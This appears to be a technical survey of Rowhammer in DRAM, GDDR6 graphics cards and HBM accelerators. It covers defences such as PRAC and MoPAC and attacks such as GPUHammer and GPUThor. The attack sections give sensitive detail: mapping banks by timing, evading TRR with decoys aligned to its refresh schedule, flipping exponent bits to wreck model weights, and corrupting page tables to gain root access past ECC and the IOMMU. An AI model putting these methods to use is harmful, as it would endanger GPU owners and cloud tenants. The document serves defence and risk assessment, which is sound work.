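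Because Chronus also prevents the wave attack, it can use a higher back-off threshold than PRAC. In simulations by Canpolat and colleagues, Chronus slowed programs by less than 0.1% at a Rowhammer threshold of 1,000. At a threshold of 20, it slowed them by 8.3%, compared with 81.2% for PRAC. The simulator's timing error exaggerates Chronus's advantage at 1,000 but has less effect at 20, where pauses cause most of the slowdown.

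The disadvantage is that opening a second row raises the energy of each row access by 19%. Total DRAM energy rose by 10.3% at a threshold of 1,000. Chips also limit how many rows they can open in a short period, because opening a row draws a burst of current. Woo and colleagues warn that Chronus could need twice as long for the same number of activations, which might slow the memory again.

### Combining counter updates

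CnC-PRAC reduces this energy use by holding updates in a small buffer until it has four for the same counter row, which it then makes together. Updates often share a row. Among any 64 updates, an average of six belonged to the busiest of the bank's 64 counter rows.

Lin and colleagues tested a shared buffer of 192 bytes per bank and a larger version of 384 bytes with separate space for each counter row. Compared with Chronus, the shared buffer cut the openings of counter rows by 73% and the larger version cut them by 82%. The extra energy fell from 2.1% to 1% with the shared buffer and 0.84% with the larger version, with a slowdown below 0.5%. These energy figures exclude what the chip uses when idle, so they are not comparable with the 10.3% above.

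Caching recently used counters saved little energy. In programs that use a lot of memory, half of all activations were spread over about 7,500 rows per bank, so a cache with room for 64 counters contained the right one less than 3.5% of the time.

### Pausing only the affected banks

*PRACtical* leaves the counters in the data rows but lets the controller open another row in the same bank while a counter update finishes. The two rows must be in subarrays that do not share sense amplifiers. They nearly always are, since only 1.24% of row conflicts involved the same subarray or an adjacent one. The controller needs a map of the subarrays, which the chip would supply at startup.

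The design also pauses only the banks that need preventive refreshes. Programs ran 7% to 9% faster than with PRAC at back-off thresholds of 64 to 256, and within about 1% of their speed on unprotected memory. Most of the improvement came from the overlapping updates, and the shorter pauses added only two or three percentage points. Limiting the pauses mainly saves energy, because it avoids unnecessary refreshes in the other banks. PRAC used 19% more energy than *PRACtical* on average. The extra circuits would enlarge the chip by an estimated 0.03%.

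### Updating counters at random

MoPAC skips most counter updates. If the chip updates a counter after one activation in eight, chosen at random, it can add eight each time and get the right total on average. An individual total can be too low, so the chip must raise alerts earlier.

This allowance takes up a larger share of a low threshold. Over 500 activations, the chip makes about 62 updates, with a typical random error of seven, or 12%. Over 250 activations, it makes about 31, with a typical error of five, or 17%, so MoPAC must sample more often at lower thresholds. Woo and colleagues give a rate of one activation in eight for a threshold of 500 and one in four for 250, with average slowdowns of 1.8% and 6.5%.

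*Terracotta* (2026), which proposes a more flexible interface between memory and controller, tested a version of MoPAC called MoPAC-C. At a threshold of 250, four-core workloads ran at 97% of their unprotected speed with MoPAC-C, compared with 93% with PRAC. MoPAC still needs a counter for every row, so it saves time but not counter area.

### Graphics processors and neural networks

The results above come mainly from programs running on CPUs. A neural network on a GPU uses memory differently, in some ways that would reduce the slowdown from PRAC's longer timings. Reading weights in order uses all the data in a row before moving to the next, so it causes few row conflicts. GPUs can also run other threads while one waits for data, and their memory has many banks that those threads can use.

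Other differences would increase the overhead. Fixed delays matter more in fast memory, and rows of one or two kilobytes require more activations for the same data than the eight-kilobyte rows of a typical DDR5 module. Recommendation models, which look up scattered entries in large tables, would cause many conflicts. Their most popular entries could also push a few rows towards the alert threshold.

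The time lost to alerts would depend on whether the chip resets its counters at ordinary refreshes. Suppose a language model reads all its weights 100 times a second, and the controller has to open each row ten times per reading. With resets, each row's counter would reach only 32 in a 32-millisecond refresh window, far below an alert threshold of 1,000. Without resets, nearly all the rows would reach 1,000 after about a second, at almost the same time. Protecting the neighbours of 65,536 rows, at 350 nanoseconds per row, would take about 23 milliseconds. That is only about 2% of the time on average, but the pauses would come close together and could noticeably delay a response.

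## Attacks on graphics cards with GDDR6 memory

Graphics cards with GDDR6 memory rely on target row refresh (TRR), and many also offer error correction. Between July 2025 and August 2026, researchers published five Rowhammer attacks on Nvidia cards with this memory. The first flipped eight bits in four banks and ruined the accuracy of neural networks. The latest flipped tens of thousands of bits and took control of the host computer even with error correction on.

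### What hinders and helps hammering on a GPU

A GPU takes about 300 nanoseconds to fetch data from its memory, four to five times as long as a CPU. Lin and colleagues had to overcome this delay to build GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. A program that waits for each request to finish before sending the next can activate rows only about 107,000 times in 32 milliseconds. If it spreads these activations over 20 rows to evade TRR, each row receives about 5,300, too few to flip bits in most memory.

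The attacker also has less time between refreshes. On an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, the team measured a refresh command every 1,407 nanoseconds. Refreshing every row takes about 16,400 commands, so the refresh window is 23 milliseconds, compared with 32 milliseconds in DDR5.

GPUs also merge memory requests to save bandwidth. They run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the memory controller can combine several requests from one warp for the same row. Three requests for a row may therefore open it only once.

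Nvidia's GPUs also hide physical addresses, even from administrators, so the researchers timed pairs of requests to work out which addresses shared a bank. Two rows in the same bank take longer to read than two rows in different banks. Times also varied with the distance between the processor and each memory chip, from 280 to 370 nanoseconds for single requests, so the team compared only addresses with similar access times. Mapping one bank took about four hours, but the map stayed valid after a restart because the driver placed very large blocks of data in the same physical memory each time.

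The GPU's parallel threads make up for its slow memory because other threads can send requests while one waits. With eight warps, GPUHammer made about 620,000 activations in 32 milliseconds, close to the limit of about 700,000 set by the row cycle time. Since the Ampere generation, Nvidia GPUs have had an instruction that removes data from the cache, so an attacker does not need the elaborate access sequences used in browser attacks.

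### GPUHammer's eight flips

GPUHammer had to pause briefly in each refresh interval to stay synchronised with refresh. This left time for at most 24 activations per interval, or about 393,000 per refresh window.

The team hammered four banks on each of three GPUs with error correction off, spending 30 hours on each bank. Eight bits flipped on the A6000, with at least one in each bank tested. None flipped on a laptop RTX 3080 with GDDR6 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory.

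A known vulnerable bit flipped only when the pattern included at least 17 different rows, so the researchers inferred that the TRR tracker holds 16 rows per bank. With so many rows in the pattern, each could receive only one activation per refresh interval, or about 16,400 per refresh window. The most vulnerable row needed about 12,300 activations to flip, and the others needed up to about 16,000. GPUHammer therefore had barely enough activations to flip these rows and would have missed any that needed more than 16,400, so the low number of flips does not show that the memory resists Rowhammer.

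All eight flips came from hammering on one side of the victim row, so the 12,300 figure is the number of activations of a single aggressor row. It is not directly comparable with the double-sided thresholds cited for DDR5.

### How one flip ruins a neural network

A 16-bit weight stores an exponent and a fraction, and its size is normally:

2<sup>exponent − 15</sup> × (1 + fraction)

The highest exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311. Most weights in a trained network are smaller than 1 and have a 0 in this position, so an attacker needs a flip from 0 to 1. Six of the eight flips on the A6000 were from 0 to 1.

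An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. If the total is normally about 1 and the corrupted weight receives an input of 0.5, that product alone adds about 655. Later layers pass this error on, and the network's answer may then hardly depend on the image.

Lin and colleagues demonstrated this on five image-recognition networks. One bit flip reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, and the accuracy of the other four also fell to 0.1% or less. The test images came from 1,000 categories, so random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time.

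The loss of accuracy depended greatly on which bit flipped. The researchers tried four flips from 0 to 1. Two changed the highest exponent bit and destroyed the accuracy of every network. The other two changed fraction bits and reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The attacker did not need to know which weight was most important. The team tried 50 different weights per network, which took about 30 minutes, and reported the worst result. On average, eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of the original accuracy. The attack did little damage to networks with 32-bit weights, because none of the available flips matched the highest exponent bit of that format.

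The damage a bit flip can do also depends on the number format of the weights. Bfloat16, a common format for language models, has eight exponent bits, so flipping the highest one from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 2<sup>128</sup>. In an 8-bit integer, a single flip changes the value by at most 128 steps, about half the full range.

The demonstration required the attacker and the victim to take turns on the same GPU. A typical turn lasts 250 milliseconds, or about ten refresh windows, which is long enough to flip a bit. The victim also used a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, which let the attacker place the victim's weights on a vulnerable row. A different memory manager could make this step harder.

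### From damaged weights to control of the computer

A GPU keeps its page tables in its own memory. If a bit flip changes a page table entry so that it points to another page table, the attacker may be able to change that table and reach any data on the card. GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, all published in 2026, used this method.

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues caused more bit flips by hammering victim rows from both sides. The GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks could also reach the computer's main memory through the GPU and gain root access. Both worked only when the IOMMU, a unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can access, was off. According to Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, the IOMMU is off by default in the computer's firmware settings.

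*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed how to take control of a computer with the IOMMU on. Even then, the GPU must be able to write some of the data that its driver uses on the CPU. The attack corrupted this data to make the driver write to protected parts of main memory. An ordinary program with access to the GPU could then gain root access, even on a computer with no other users.

GPUBreach also worked against other programs on the card. The researchers extracted secret keys from Nvidia's library for post-quantum cryptography and copied the weights of a language model. In another test, they changed a single branch in the code of Nvidia's mathematics library and reduced a model's accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. Checking the model's weights would not reveal this attack, because it leaves them unchanged.

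Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare the number of flips in the earlier attacks, all on an RTX A6000 with error correction off:

| Attack | Flips per bank | Most serious result | IOMMU setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2.0 | Ruined neural networks' accuracy | Not involved |
| GeForge | 2.2 | Root access | Off |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | Root access | On |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | Root access | Off |

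Press accounts give other counts. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* gives GDDRHammer's average as 129 flips per bank. Tom's Hardware reports that GeForge caused 202 flips on the A6000 and 1,171 on an RTX 3060. The A6000 total would match 2.2 flips per bank if the team hammered about 92 banks.

More bit flips mainly save the attacker time. GPUBreach could take control with fewer than six flips per bank, because a page-table attack needs only one flip in a suitable position.

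### GPUThor and the schedule of TRR

The earlier GPU attacks activated aggressor and decoy rows at about the same rate. Blacksmith had shown on CPUs that uneven hammering works much better, but GPUs merge the repeated requests that this requires. Lin and colleagues believe this is why GeForge's uneven pattern became nearly uniform.

GPUThor timed sets of nine memory requests to study how the GPU merges them. Requests for nine different rows took 484 nanoseconds. When one warp requested the same row more than once, the time fell to 469 nanoseconds, which suggested that the GPU had merged some of the requests. Repeated requests from different warps could remain separate, so the researchers could activate the aggressor rows more often than the decoys.

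To find out how often TRR acted, the researchers took a bit they could already flip and tried patterns that repeated after different numbers of refresh intervals. They could reproduce the flip with patterns of 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 18, 24 and 36 intervals, all of which divide 72. They concluded that the chip performs preventive refreshes about once every 72 intervals. Earlier researchers had assumed it did so at every interval.

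The divisors keep the pattern aligned with TRR. If a pattern lasts six intervals, it repeats exactly 12 times between preventive refreshes, so TRR always acts at the same point in the pattern, and the attacker can put decoys there. With a five-interval pattern, TRR would act two intervals later in the pattern each time and eventually reach every point in it.

At one action per 72 intervals, the chip has only about 228 opportunities per refresh window to protect rows in a bank. GPUThor averages 6.6 aggressor activations per interval, or 475 between opportunities. It reaches a threshold of 12,300 activations if the chip misses the aggressors only about 26 times in a row.

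Even a tracker that picked a recent activation at random and refreshed that row's neighbours would not protect the victim for long at this rate. With 24 activations per interval, 27.5% would be of aggressor rows. The chance that 26 picks would all miss the aggressors is 0.725<sup>26</sup>, or about 1 in 4,300. Allowing for repeated attempts, a bit in the victim row would flip after roughly two seconds of hammering. The chip would need more frequent preventive refreshes as well as random selection.

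Bit flips became unreliable above about seven aggressor activations per interval, whether the researchers used one aggressor or divided the activations between two. They suggest that the chip always refreshes a victim if its neighbours receive more than a certain share of all activations. However, their experiments with decoys suggested that the tracker keeps no counts, or only very small ones. These explanations are hard to reconcile, and the exact design remains unknown.

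### Flips on four workstation cards

The team ran both GPUHammer and GPUThor on four Ampere cards with error correction off. They hammered four banks per card for 24 hours each:

| Card | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Lowest measured threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | About 73,000 | 12,400 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | About 75,000 | 13,600 |
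| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | About 378,000 | 15,800 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | About 114,000 | 12,300 |

Blacksmith reached about 550,000 flips per gigabyte in the worst DDR4 memory it tested, so the A5000 was nearly as vulnerable. The A5000 had by far the most flips of the four cards but also the highest minimum threshold, so a card's minimum threshold is a poor predictor of how many other rows will fail under stronger hammering.

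The researchers' figure of up to 23,500 times as many flips compares GPUThor on the A5000 with the original GPUHammer result on the A6000. When they ran both attacks on the same card, the increase ranged from 143-fold on the A5000 to 2,602-fold on the A6000. On the A6000, this cut the time needed to gain control through page tables from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes.

### Error correction under heavy hammering

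These cards can store two check bytes for every 32 bytes of data. Lin and colleagues infer that each check byte protects 16 of the data bytes with a SECDED code. They sometimes saw the card correct two flips in the same 32 bytes, which is consistent with two separate codes.

Eight check bits can guarantee detection of every double error in at most 120 bits of data, but in the inferred layout they cover 16 bytes, or 128 bits. If the inference is right, some double errors must escape detection, although the researchers did not report any that did.

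In their tests without error correction, they found 387 places where two bits flipped within 16 bytes and two where three did. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips. These counts estimate what a SECDED code would have to handle. TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l’attacco che aggira l’ECC delle GPU NVIDIA* incorrectly attributes the counts to tests with error correction on.

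The team could turn on error correction only on its own A6000, because the cloud provider did not offer the option for the other three cards. In four banks of the A6000, GPUThor caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that the card miscorrected without stopping the program.

After an uncorrectable error, the card stops every program and needs a reset. GPUThor caused about one such error per hour on average, although some press accounts report one reset every two hours. If each recovery takes 18 minutes, the card is unavailable about 23% of the time, or 5.5 hours a day.

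The card also replaces a row after an uncorrectable error, but it has only eight spare rows per bank. On the A6000, the ninth error in one bank occurred within 18 hours. The card then reported a repair failure, which makes the card eligible for replacement under warranty.

### Host takeover with error correction on

Lin and colleagues used two kinds of error to gain root access to the host while error correction was on. They demonstrated this only on the A6000.

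The wrongly corrected triple bit flip let the attacking program keep running with a corrupted page table. The program could then use the GPUBreach method to gain root access even with the IOMMU on.

A double flip could also help the attacker. The GPU did not stop programs immediately after detecting one, so the attacking program could use the corrupted page table for up to 10 milliseconds. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 affected bits suitable for the attack. With the IOMMU off, the attacker gained root access in less than one millisecond and kept it after the GPU program stopped. The researchers assumed that the attacker had already found the necessary operating system address through another leak.

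Error correction makes the attack much slower but does not prevent it. With error correction enabled, preparing the attack took about four days and gaining access to memory then took less than two minutes, compared with 1.1 minutes for the whole process without it.

With the IOMMU also turned on, the attacker needs rarer errors. The takeover with both protections on relied on a single triple flip found in four banks. The A6000 has 384 banks, so it may contain many similar weaknesses, but finding them would take a day or more per bank.

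### Cards without flips

The researchers also tried their attacks on cards that showed no flips:

| Memory | Cards | Attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | Laptop RTX 3080 | GPUHammer and GPUThor |
| GDDR6 | A10, L4, L40 and the RTX Ada workstation cards from 2000 to 6000 | GPUThor |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | GPUThor |
| HBM2 | A30 | GPUThor |
| HBM2e | A100 | GPUHammer |

Lin and colleagues tested the A10, L4, L40 and A30 server GPUs and found no bit flips. TecnoAndroid says GPUThor remains feasible on the A100, but the team did not test it on that card. They argue only that the A100's error correction could still fail if an attacker flipped three bits in one protected word.

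The A10 uses the same processor design as the A6000, and the laptop RTX 3080 uses the same one as the A4000. The difference in flips may therefore come from the memory chips or their settings. The A6000 in the study had Samsung memory, but the researchers could not identify the manufacturer of the memory in the cloud cards.

Lin and colleagues suggest that other cards may have a different form of TRR or not be vulnerable to Rowhammer at all. Some GDDR6X chips may also use refresh management. On newer cards with GDDR7, on-die ECC could hide single bit flips. Tom's Hardware reports that most of the 25 GDDR6 cards tested were vulnerable, while cards with GDDR6X and GDDR7 withstood the attacks.

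These results show that the published attacks do not work on those cards without changes, but not that the cards are safe. GPUThor tested only one gigabyte of memory on each of the other cards, using patterns the researchers had developed on vulnerable Ampere cards. An attack can also greatly understate a card's vulnerability. GPUHammer found only 23 flips on the A4000, where GPUThor later found 18,192.

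In *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, Sims writes that cards of the newer Ada generation are also vulnerable. However, Sims names only the RTX 3060 and A6000, both from the Ampere generation, as cards on which researchers demonstrated the attack.

### Nvidia's guidance and the cost of error correction

In July 2025, after the disclosure of GPUHammer, Nvidia published a security notice recommending that users turn on error correction. According to Lin and colleagues, the notice suggested that Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs might all be affected. The recommendation was reasonable at the time because researchers had found only isolated single-bit flips.

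Error correction on GDDR6 cards stores its check bits in ordinary memory, which takes up 6.25% of the capacity, or 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes. In the GPUHammer study, it also reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. The GPUBreach team found that two cloud providers left it off by default on A6000 and A4000 cards.

The researchers disclosed GPUThor to Nvidia on 29 April 2026. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia issued a second notice on 21 August and now recommends isolation in addition to error correction. Isolation protects users from one another, but an ordinary program run by a single user can take over the computer with GPUBreach or GPUThor. Vulnerable cards therefore also need the IOMMU turned on and controls on who can run programs on the GPU.

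Administrators can also watch the card's count of corrected errors. Heavy hammering on the A6000 can flip about 1,500 bits per hour, which would noticeably raise the count, but a careful attacker may cause fewer errors. The counter also becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. If the card corrects a triple flip wrongly, it does not report an uncorrectable error, so an administrator could mistake the result for a successful repair.

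Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction and defences such as refresh management or per-row activation counting, which owners cannot add to existing cards. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reported no patch for GPUThor as of September 2026. The researchers plan to release its code, which would let other teams test more cards but also make the attack easier to repeat.

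## High-bandwidth memory in data-centre accelerators

Large AI models usually run on accelerators with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, rather than on cards with GDDR6. Researchers have flipped bits in HBM2, an older version, on test boards. No published attack has flipped a bit in a GPU's HBM, but researchers have tried only a few hammering patterns on two GPU models.

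### How HBM differs from other memory

An HBM stack is several DRAM dies on top of a base die, connected by vertical wires through the silicon. The stack sits beside the processor in the same package. Its cells work like those in other DRAM, so stacking them does not remove the cause of Rowhammer.

An HBM2 stack has up to eight independent channels, and JEDEC specifies 16 for HBM3 and 32 for HBM4. The HBM2 stacks that researchers have tested have 256 banks across their eight channels. An attacker therefore has many banks to search for weak rows, but hammering within one bank is no faster than in DDR5. A program can activate rows in an HBM2 bank up to 78 times between refresh commands, or about 640,000 times in a 32-millisecond refresh window.

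Each HBM row holds only one kilobyte and lies on a single die. A defence in the HBM controller therefore avoids a problem found in DDR5, where a row's neighbours can differ from chip to chip. However, HBM cannot directly use Chipkill, which spreads each word over several chips so that it can repair all the errors from one of them, because HBM stores each word on one die.

The packaging makes testing much harder. Researchers can move a DDR5 module to a test board or put an adapter under it to record its commands, but they cannot remove the memory from a GPU. Lin and colleagues give this as the reason they tested so few GPUs, which can cost thousands of dollars each. Researchers could study HBM2 in detail because some FPGA boards include it and let them use their own memory controller.

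### Thresholds in HBM2

Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues tested one HBM2 stack in *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips* (2023) and then six in *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023). With refresh and error correction off, double-sided hammering flipped bits in every row tested. Across the six stacks, the lowest threshold for a bit flip ranged from 14,531 to 18,087 activations of each neighbouring row. The weakest row took 1.3 milliseconds to fail.

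These thresholds are somewhat higher than the 10,000 measured in DDR4 and the 5,000 to 12,000 cited for DDR5, but the difference offers little protection because flipping a bit in the weakest row takes less than 5% of the activations possible in one refresh window. The researchers did not know when the chips were made, and they tested only six stacks, so other HBM2 stacks may have lower thresholds.

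The number of bit flips varied considerably between channels in the same stack, and in one stack the worst channel had twice as many as the best. Channels fell into pairs with similar results, probably because each pair shares a die. The worst pair differed from stack to stack, so results from one channel are a poor guide to the others. An attacker could save time by finding the weakest channel and attacking only that one.

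Heavy hammering flipped up to 247 of the 8,192 bits in a row. In one stack, about 975,000 of the 18 million 64-bit words tested had more than two flips, the most that SECDED is guaranteed to detect, and some had as many as 16. The researchers also consider a Chipkill-like code proposed for HBM3 inadequate on its own, because it corrects only errors confined to one small group of bits, and Rowhammer usually flips bits in several groups.

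RowPress reduced the number of activations needed by about as much as in DDR4. The next table covers rows from three channels of each stack that flipped within 32 milliseconds at every open time:

| Time open per activation | Average threshold | Lowest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 29 ns | 83,689 | 29,183 |
| 3.9 µs | 1,519 | 335 |
| 35.1 µs | 376 | 123 |
| 16 ms | 1 | 1 |

A controller can keep an HBM2 row open for 35.1 microseconds if it postpones eight refresh commands. Much shorter openings also increase bit flips. Olgun and colleagues estimate that reading a whole row in order, as a GPU does with model weights, takes about 128 nanoseconds. With 150,000 activations of each aggressor row, lengthening each opening from 29 to 116 nanoseconds raised the share of flipped bits from 0.08% to 0.73%.

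### The undocumented tracker in HBM2

The HBM2 standard includes a target row refresh (TRR) mode that the controller can switch on with a documented series of commands. Olgun and colleagues found a second, undocumented form of TRR that works without those commands. They used the U-TRR method, which Hassan and colleagues had used on DDR4.

In one high-bandwidth memory stack that researchers examined, the chip performs preventive refreshes at every 17th refresh command. Olgun and colleagues later found that the chip always treats the first row activated after a preventive refresh as an aggressor, along with any row that receives more than half of the activations between two refresh commands. It then refreshes the rows on both sides of each aggressor.

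An attacker can avoid both rules by opening a decoy row first and keeping each aggressor below half of the total activations. This attack flipped bits at the normal refresh rate. At the highest intensity tested, each aggressor received about 279,000 activations per refresh window, 19 times the lowest threshold. The attack failed with fewer than four decoys. The two rules do not explain this, so the tracker may also record a few other rows.

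The experiment, which used an FPGA board, shows that this TRR design is unsafe, but the same pattern would be harder to produce with a program on a GPU.

### Defences in HBM3 and HBM4

Later versions of HBM have more defences, but no one appears to have measured how well they work. In 2025, Lin and colleagues knew of no study of Rowhammer in HBM2E or HBM3, because researchers had no open test equipment for those versions.

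| Version | Defences described publicly | Per-row counting | Rowhammer measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | Documented TRR mode, undocumented TRR in one tested stack | None known | Lowest thresholds of 14,531 to 18,087 in six stacks |
| HBM2E | On-die ECC, though sources differ | None known | None known |
| HBM3 and HBM3E | On-die ECC, refresh management (RFM) | None known | None known |
| HBM4 | Directed refresh management (DRFM) | None known | None known |

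Lin and colleagues' papers leave it unclear whether HBM2E has on-die ECC. GPUHammer lists the A100, which uses HBM2E, among the GPUs with on-die ECC, but GPUThor mentions on-die ECC only for HBM3 and later versions.

JEDEC said that HBM4 includes DRFM to improve protection against Rowhammer. With this command, a GPU maker could put a defence such as PARA in the memory controller and let the chip identify the neighbouring rows. But JEDEC also says HBM4 is compatible with existing HBM3 controllers, which may never send the command, so an accelerator with HBM4 does not necessarily use DRFM.

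Tracking aggressors in the controller would take a lot of storage because HBM has so many banks. At a threshold of 4,000, a Graphene table needs about one kilobyte per bank, or roughly 270 kilobytes for the 256 banks in each HBM2 stack tested. HBM4 has four times as many channels, so with the same number of banks per channel, the tables would take about 1.1 megabytes per stack, and an accelerator has several stacks. Random selection does not need these tables.

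No published or announced version of HBM is known to include per-row activation counting (PRAC). When JEDEC added PRAC to DDR5 in 2024, it said that work was "underway" to bring it to other kinds of DRAM, according to the announcement reproduced by TechPowerUp. The HBM4 standard, published a year later, included directed refresh management (DRFM). If a future version adopts PRAC, HBM's many channels would limit the disruption from PRAC's alerts, since an alert that stops all the banks on one of 32 channels would leave the other 31 working.

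### Why attacks on HBM GPUs found no flips

Researchers have reported Rowhammer attempts on two GPUs with HBM, both from Nvidia. GPUHammer caused no bit flips on an A100 with HBM2E, and GPUThor caused none on an A30 with HBM2. There are four possible explanations for the lack of flips, and they may all be partly right.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the A100's memory may have a higher Rowhammer threshold than the GDDR6 in the A6000. The HBM2 measurements make complete immunity unlikely, but a moderately higher threshold would have been enough to stop GPUHammer. At the fastest rate the team reached on the A6000, hammering eight rows would activate each one about 77,500 times in 32 milliseconds, and hammering 24 rows would activate each about 26,000 times. Many HBM2 rows need more activations than that from each of two neighbours before a bit flips.

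A different defence inside the memory, even a weak one, may also have stopped the attacks. GPUThor uses patterns that repeat after up to six refresh intervals, which suits a GDDR6 tracker that acts once every 72 intervals. No one has published which tracker the A30 has, but suppose it is the one found in the HBM2 test board, which acts every 17 intervals. Because 17 and 6 have no common factor greater than 1, the tracker would act at each of the six points in the pattern in turn. If an aggressor came first after even one of those points, the chip would refresh its neighbours every 17 × 6 = 102 intervals. GPUThor makes about 6.6 aggressor activations per interval, so the aggressor would receive only about 670 between preventive refreshes. This tracker would stop GPUThor, but not an attacker who knew its schedule.

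Error correction may have hidden some bit flips. The team turned off ECC on the A100, but if its memory has on-die ECC, that could still have corrected single-bit flips before the data left the chip.

Limited testing alone could explain the results. The team hammered four banks on the A100, each with about 32,000 one-kilobyte rows, so the test covered roughly 128 megabytes, or 0.3% of the memory on a 40-gigabyte A100. If these banks were on a die less vulnerable to Rowhammer, the test would have missed more vulnerable dies elsewhere in the stack. The aggressors' row numbers were also four apart, a spacing that worked on the A6000, where rows numbered two apart appeared to be neighbours. If adjacent rows on the A100 are numbered consecutively, this spacing allows only single-sided hammering, which is weaker.

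No one has published an attempt to use GPUThor on the A100, or any attack on the H100. On the GPUHammer website, Lin and colleagues say the H100 is not currently affected. They base this on its on-die ECC, which "likely masks" single bit flips, rather than on a test. They warn that attacks causing several flips may get past the ECC.

GPUThor's code is due for release on 15 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Other teams could then adapt it to test HBM, although they would still have to work out each memory's refresh schedule and tracker.

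### What an operator can check

An operator who serves a model from HBM has several layers of protection but can confirm only some of them:

| Protection | Active by default? | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| ECC in the GPU | Depends on the system | Whether it is on, and the count of corrected errors |
| On-die ECC | Yes, where the memory has it | Little, because it hides the errors it corrects |
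| TRR in the memory | Probably | Nothing directly |
| RFM or DRFM | Unknown | Whether the memory standard includes it, but not whether the GPU uses it |
| Error containment | Built into the A100 and later server GPUs | How the GPU responds to an uncorrectable error |

Nvidia's management software shows whether ECC is on, which is worth checking on rented machines because Lin and colleagues note that Amazon and Google let customers turn it off. Customers who do so to gain speed remove the only layer of protection that an operator can easily monitor.

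Error containment limits the effects of an attack that causes detectable errors. Lin and colleagues report that an uncorrectable error on the A100 and later server GPUs stops only the program that encountered it, whereas on the workstation cards it stops every program. Some Blackwell GPUs can also replace a memory channel after repeated repairs in one bank fail. Neither feature helps if three bit flips look like one and the GPU silently "corrects" the wrong bit.

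Operators must rely on the vendor for the rest. HBM has no slot for the kind of adapter that *McSee* used to look for RFM commands in DDR5 systems. A program might detect RFM by timing its own memory requests, as LeakyHammer did in simulation, but no one appears to have published such a test on an HBM GPU. Memory can support RFM or DRFM commands that the controller never sends, so buyers can ask whether the controller sends them, how often it does so and what Rowhammer threshold the defence assumes.

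Operators can also store a checksum of each block of the model's weights and regularly check the copy in HBM against it. A mismatch shows that a bit has changed, whatever the cause, and reloading the block corrects it. However, the model may give wrong answers until the next check, and the checksums do not cover page tables or program code, which GPUBreach attacked on GDDR6 cards.

GPUThor has no CVE number, the identifier many vulnerability scanners use, so administrators cannot rely on a scanner to find the problem. OSG (2026), a network of research computing centres, pointed out the missing number when it told its security contacts about Nvidia's notice on the attack.

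### Dedicated and shared GPUs

The risk is lowest on a GPU that runs only the operator's own software. Users who send prompts to a model cannot choose which rows to activate, and normal use stays far below the measured thresholds. In the earlier example of a language model that reads all its weights 100 times a second, each row opens about 32 times per refresh window. The lowest threshold measured in HBM2 is about 450 times higher. Even if each opening lasted 3.9 microseconds, the weakest row in the RowPress test would need ten times as many openings to flip a bit.

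That margin does not protect against a malicious program. An attacker who can run code on the GPU, for example through a compromised software library, may even find the attack easier with the machine to themselves. No one has demonstrated a takeover like GPUBreach on HBM, but it still makes sense to enable the IOMMU and limit who can run programs, as on GDDR6 cards. A cloud provider that rents out whole GPUs cannot restrict its customers' programs, so it has to protect the host and reset the GPU between customers.

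Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which isolates a customer's virtual machine, assigns the entire GPU to that machine. Other customers then have no data in the same memory banks, which rules out the direct tampering demonstrated in GPUHammer.

Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one GPU among several users and gives each separate memory channels. Rowhammer needs the aggressor and victim rows to be in the same bank, so this separation should prevent one user from changing another's model weights. Lin and colleagues left other attacks on such partitions for future work. In stacked memory, channels assigned to different users may lie directly above one another, so activity in one might disturb another. Olgun and colleagues planned to test for this, but their study of six stacks reports no result.

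Time-slicing gives users turns on the whole GPU and can leave their data in the same bank. If HBM proves vulnerable, one customer could most easily damage another's model under this arrangement. Researchers don't yet know whether the memory's own defences work, but an operator with valuable weights can avoid the risk by choosing a dedicated GPU or separate memory channels.
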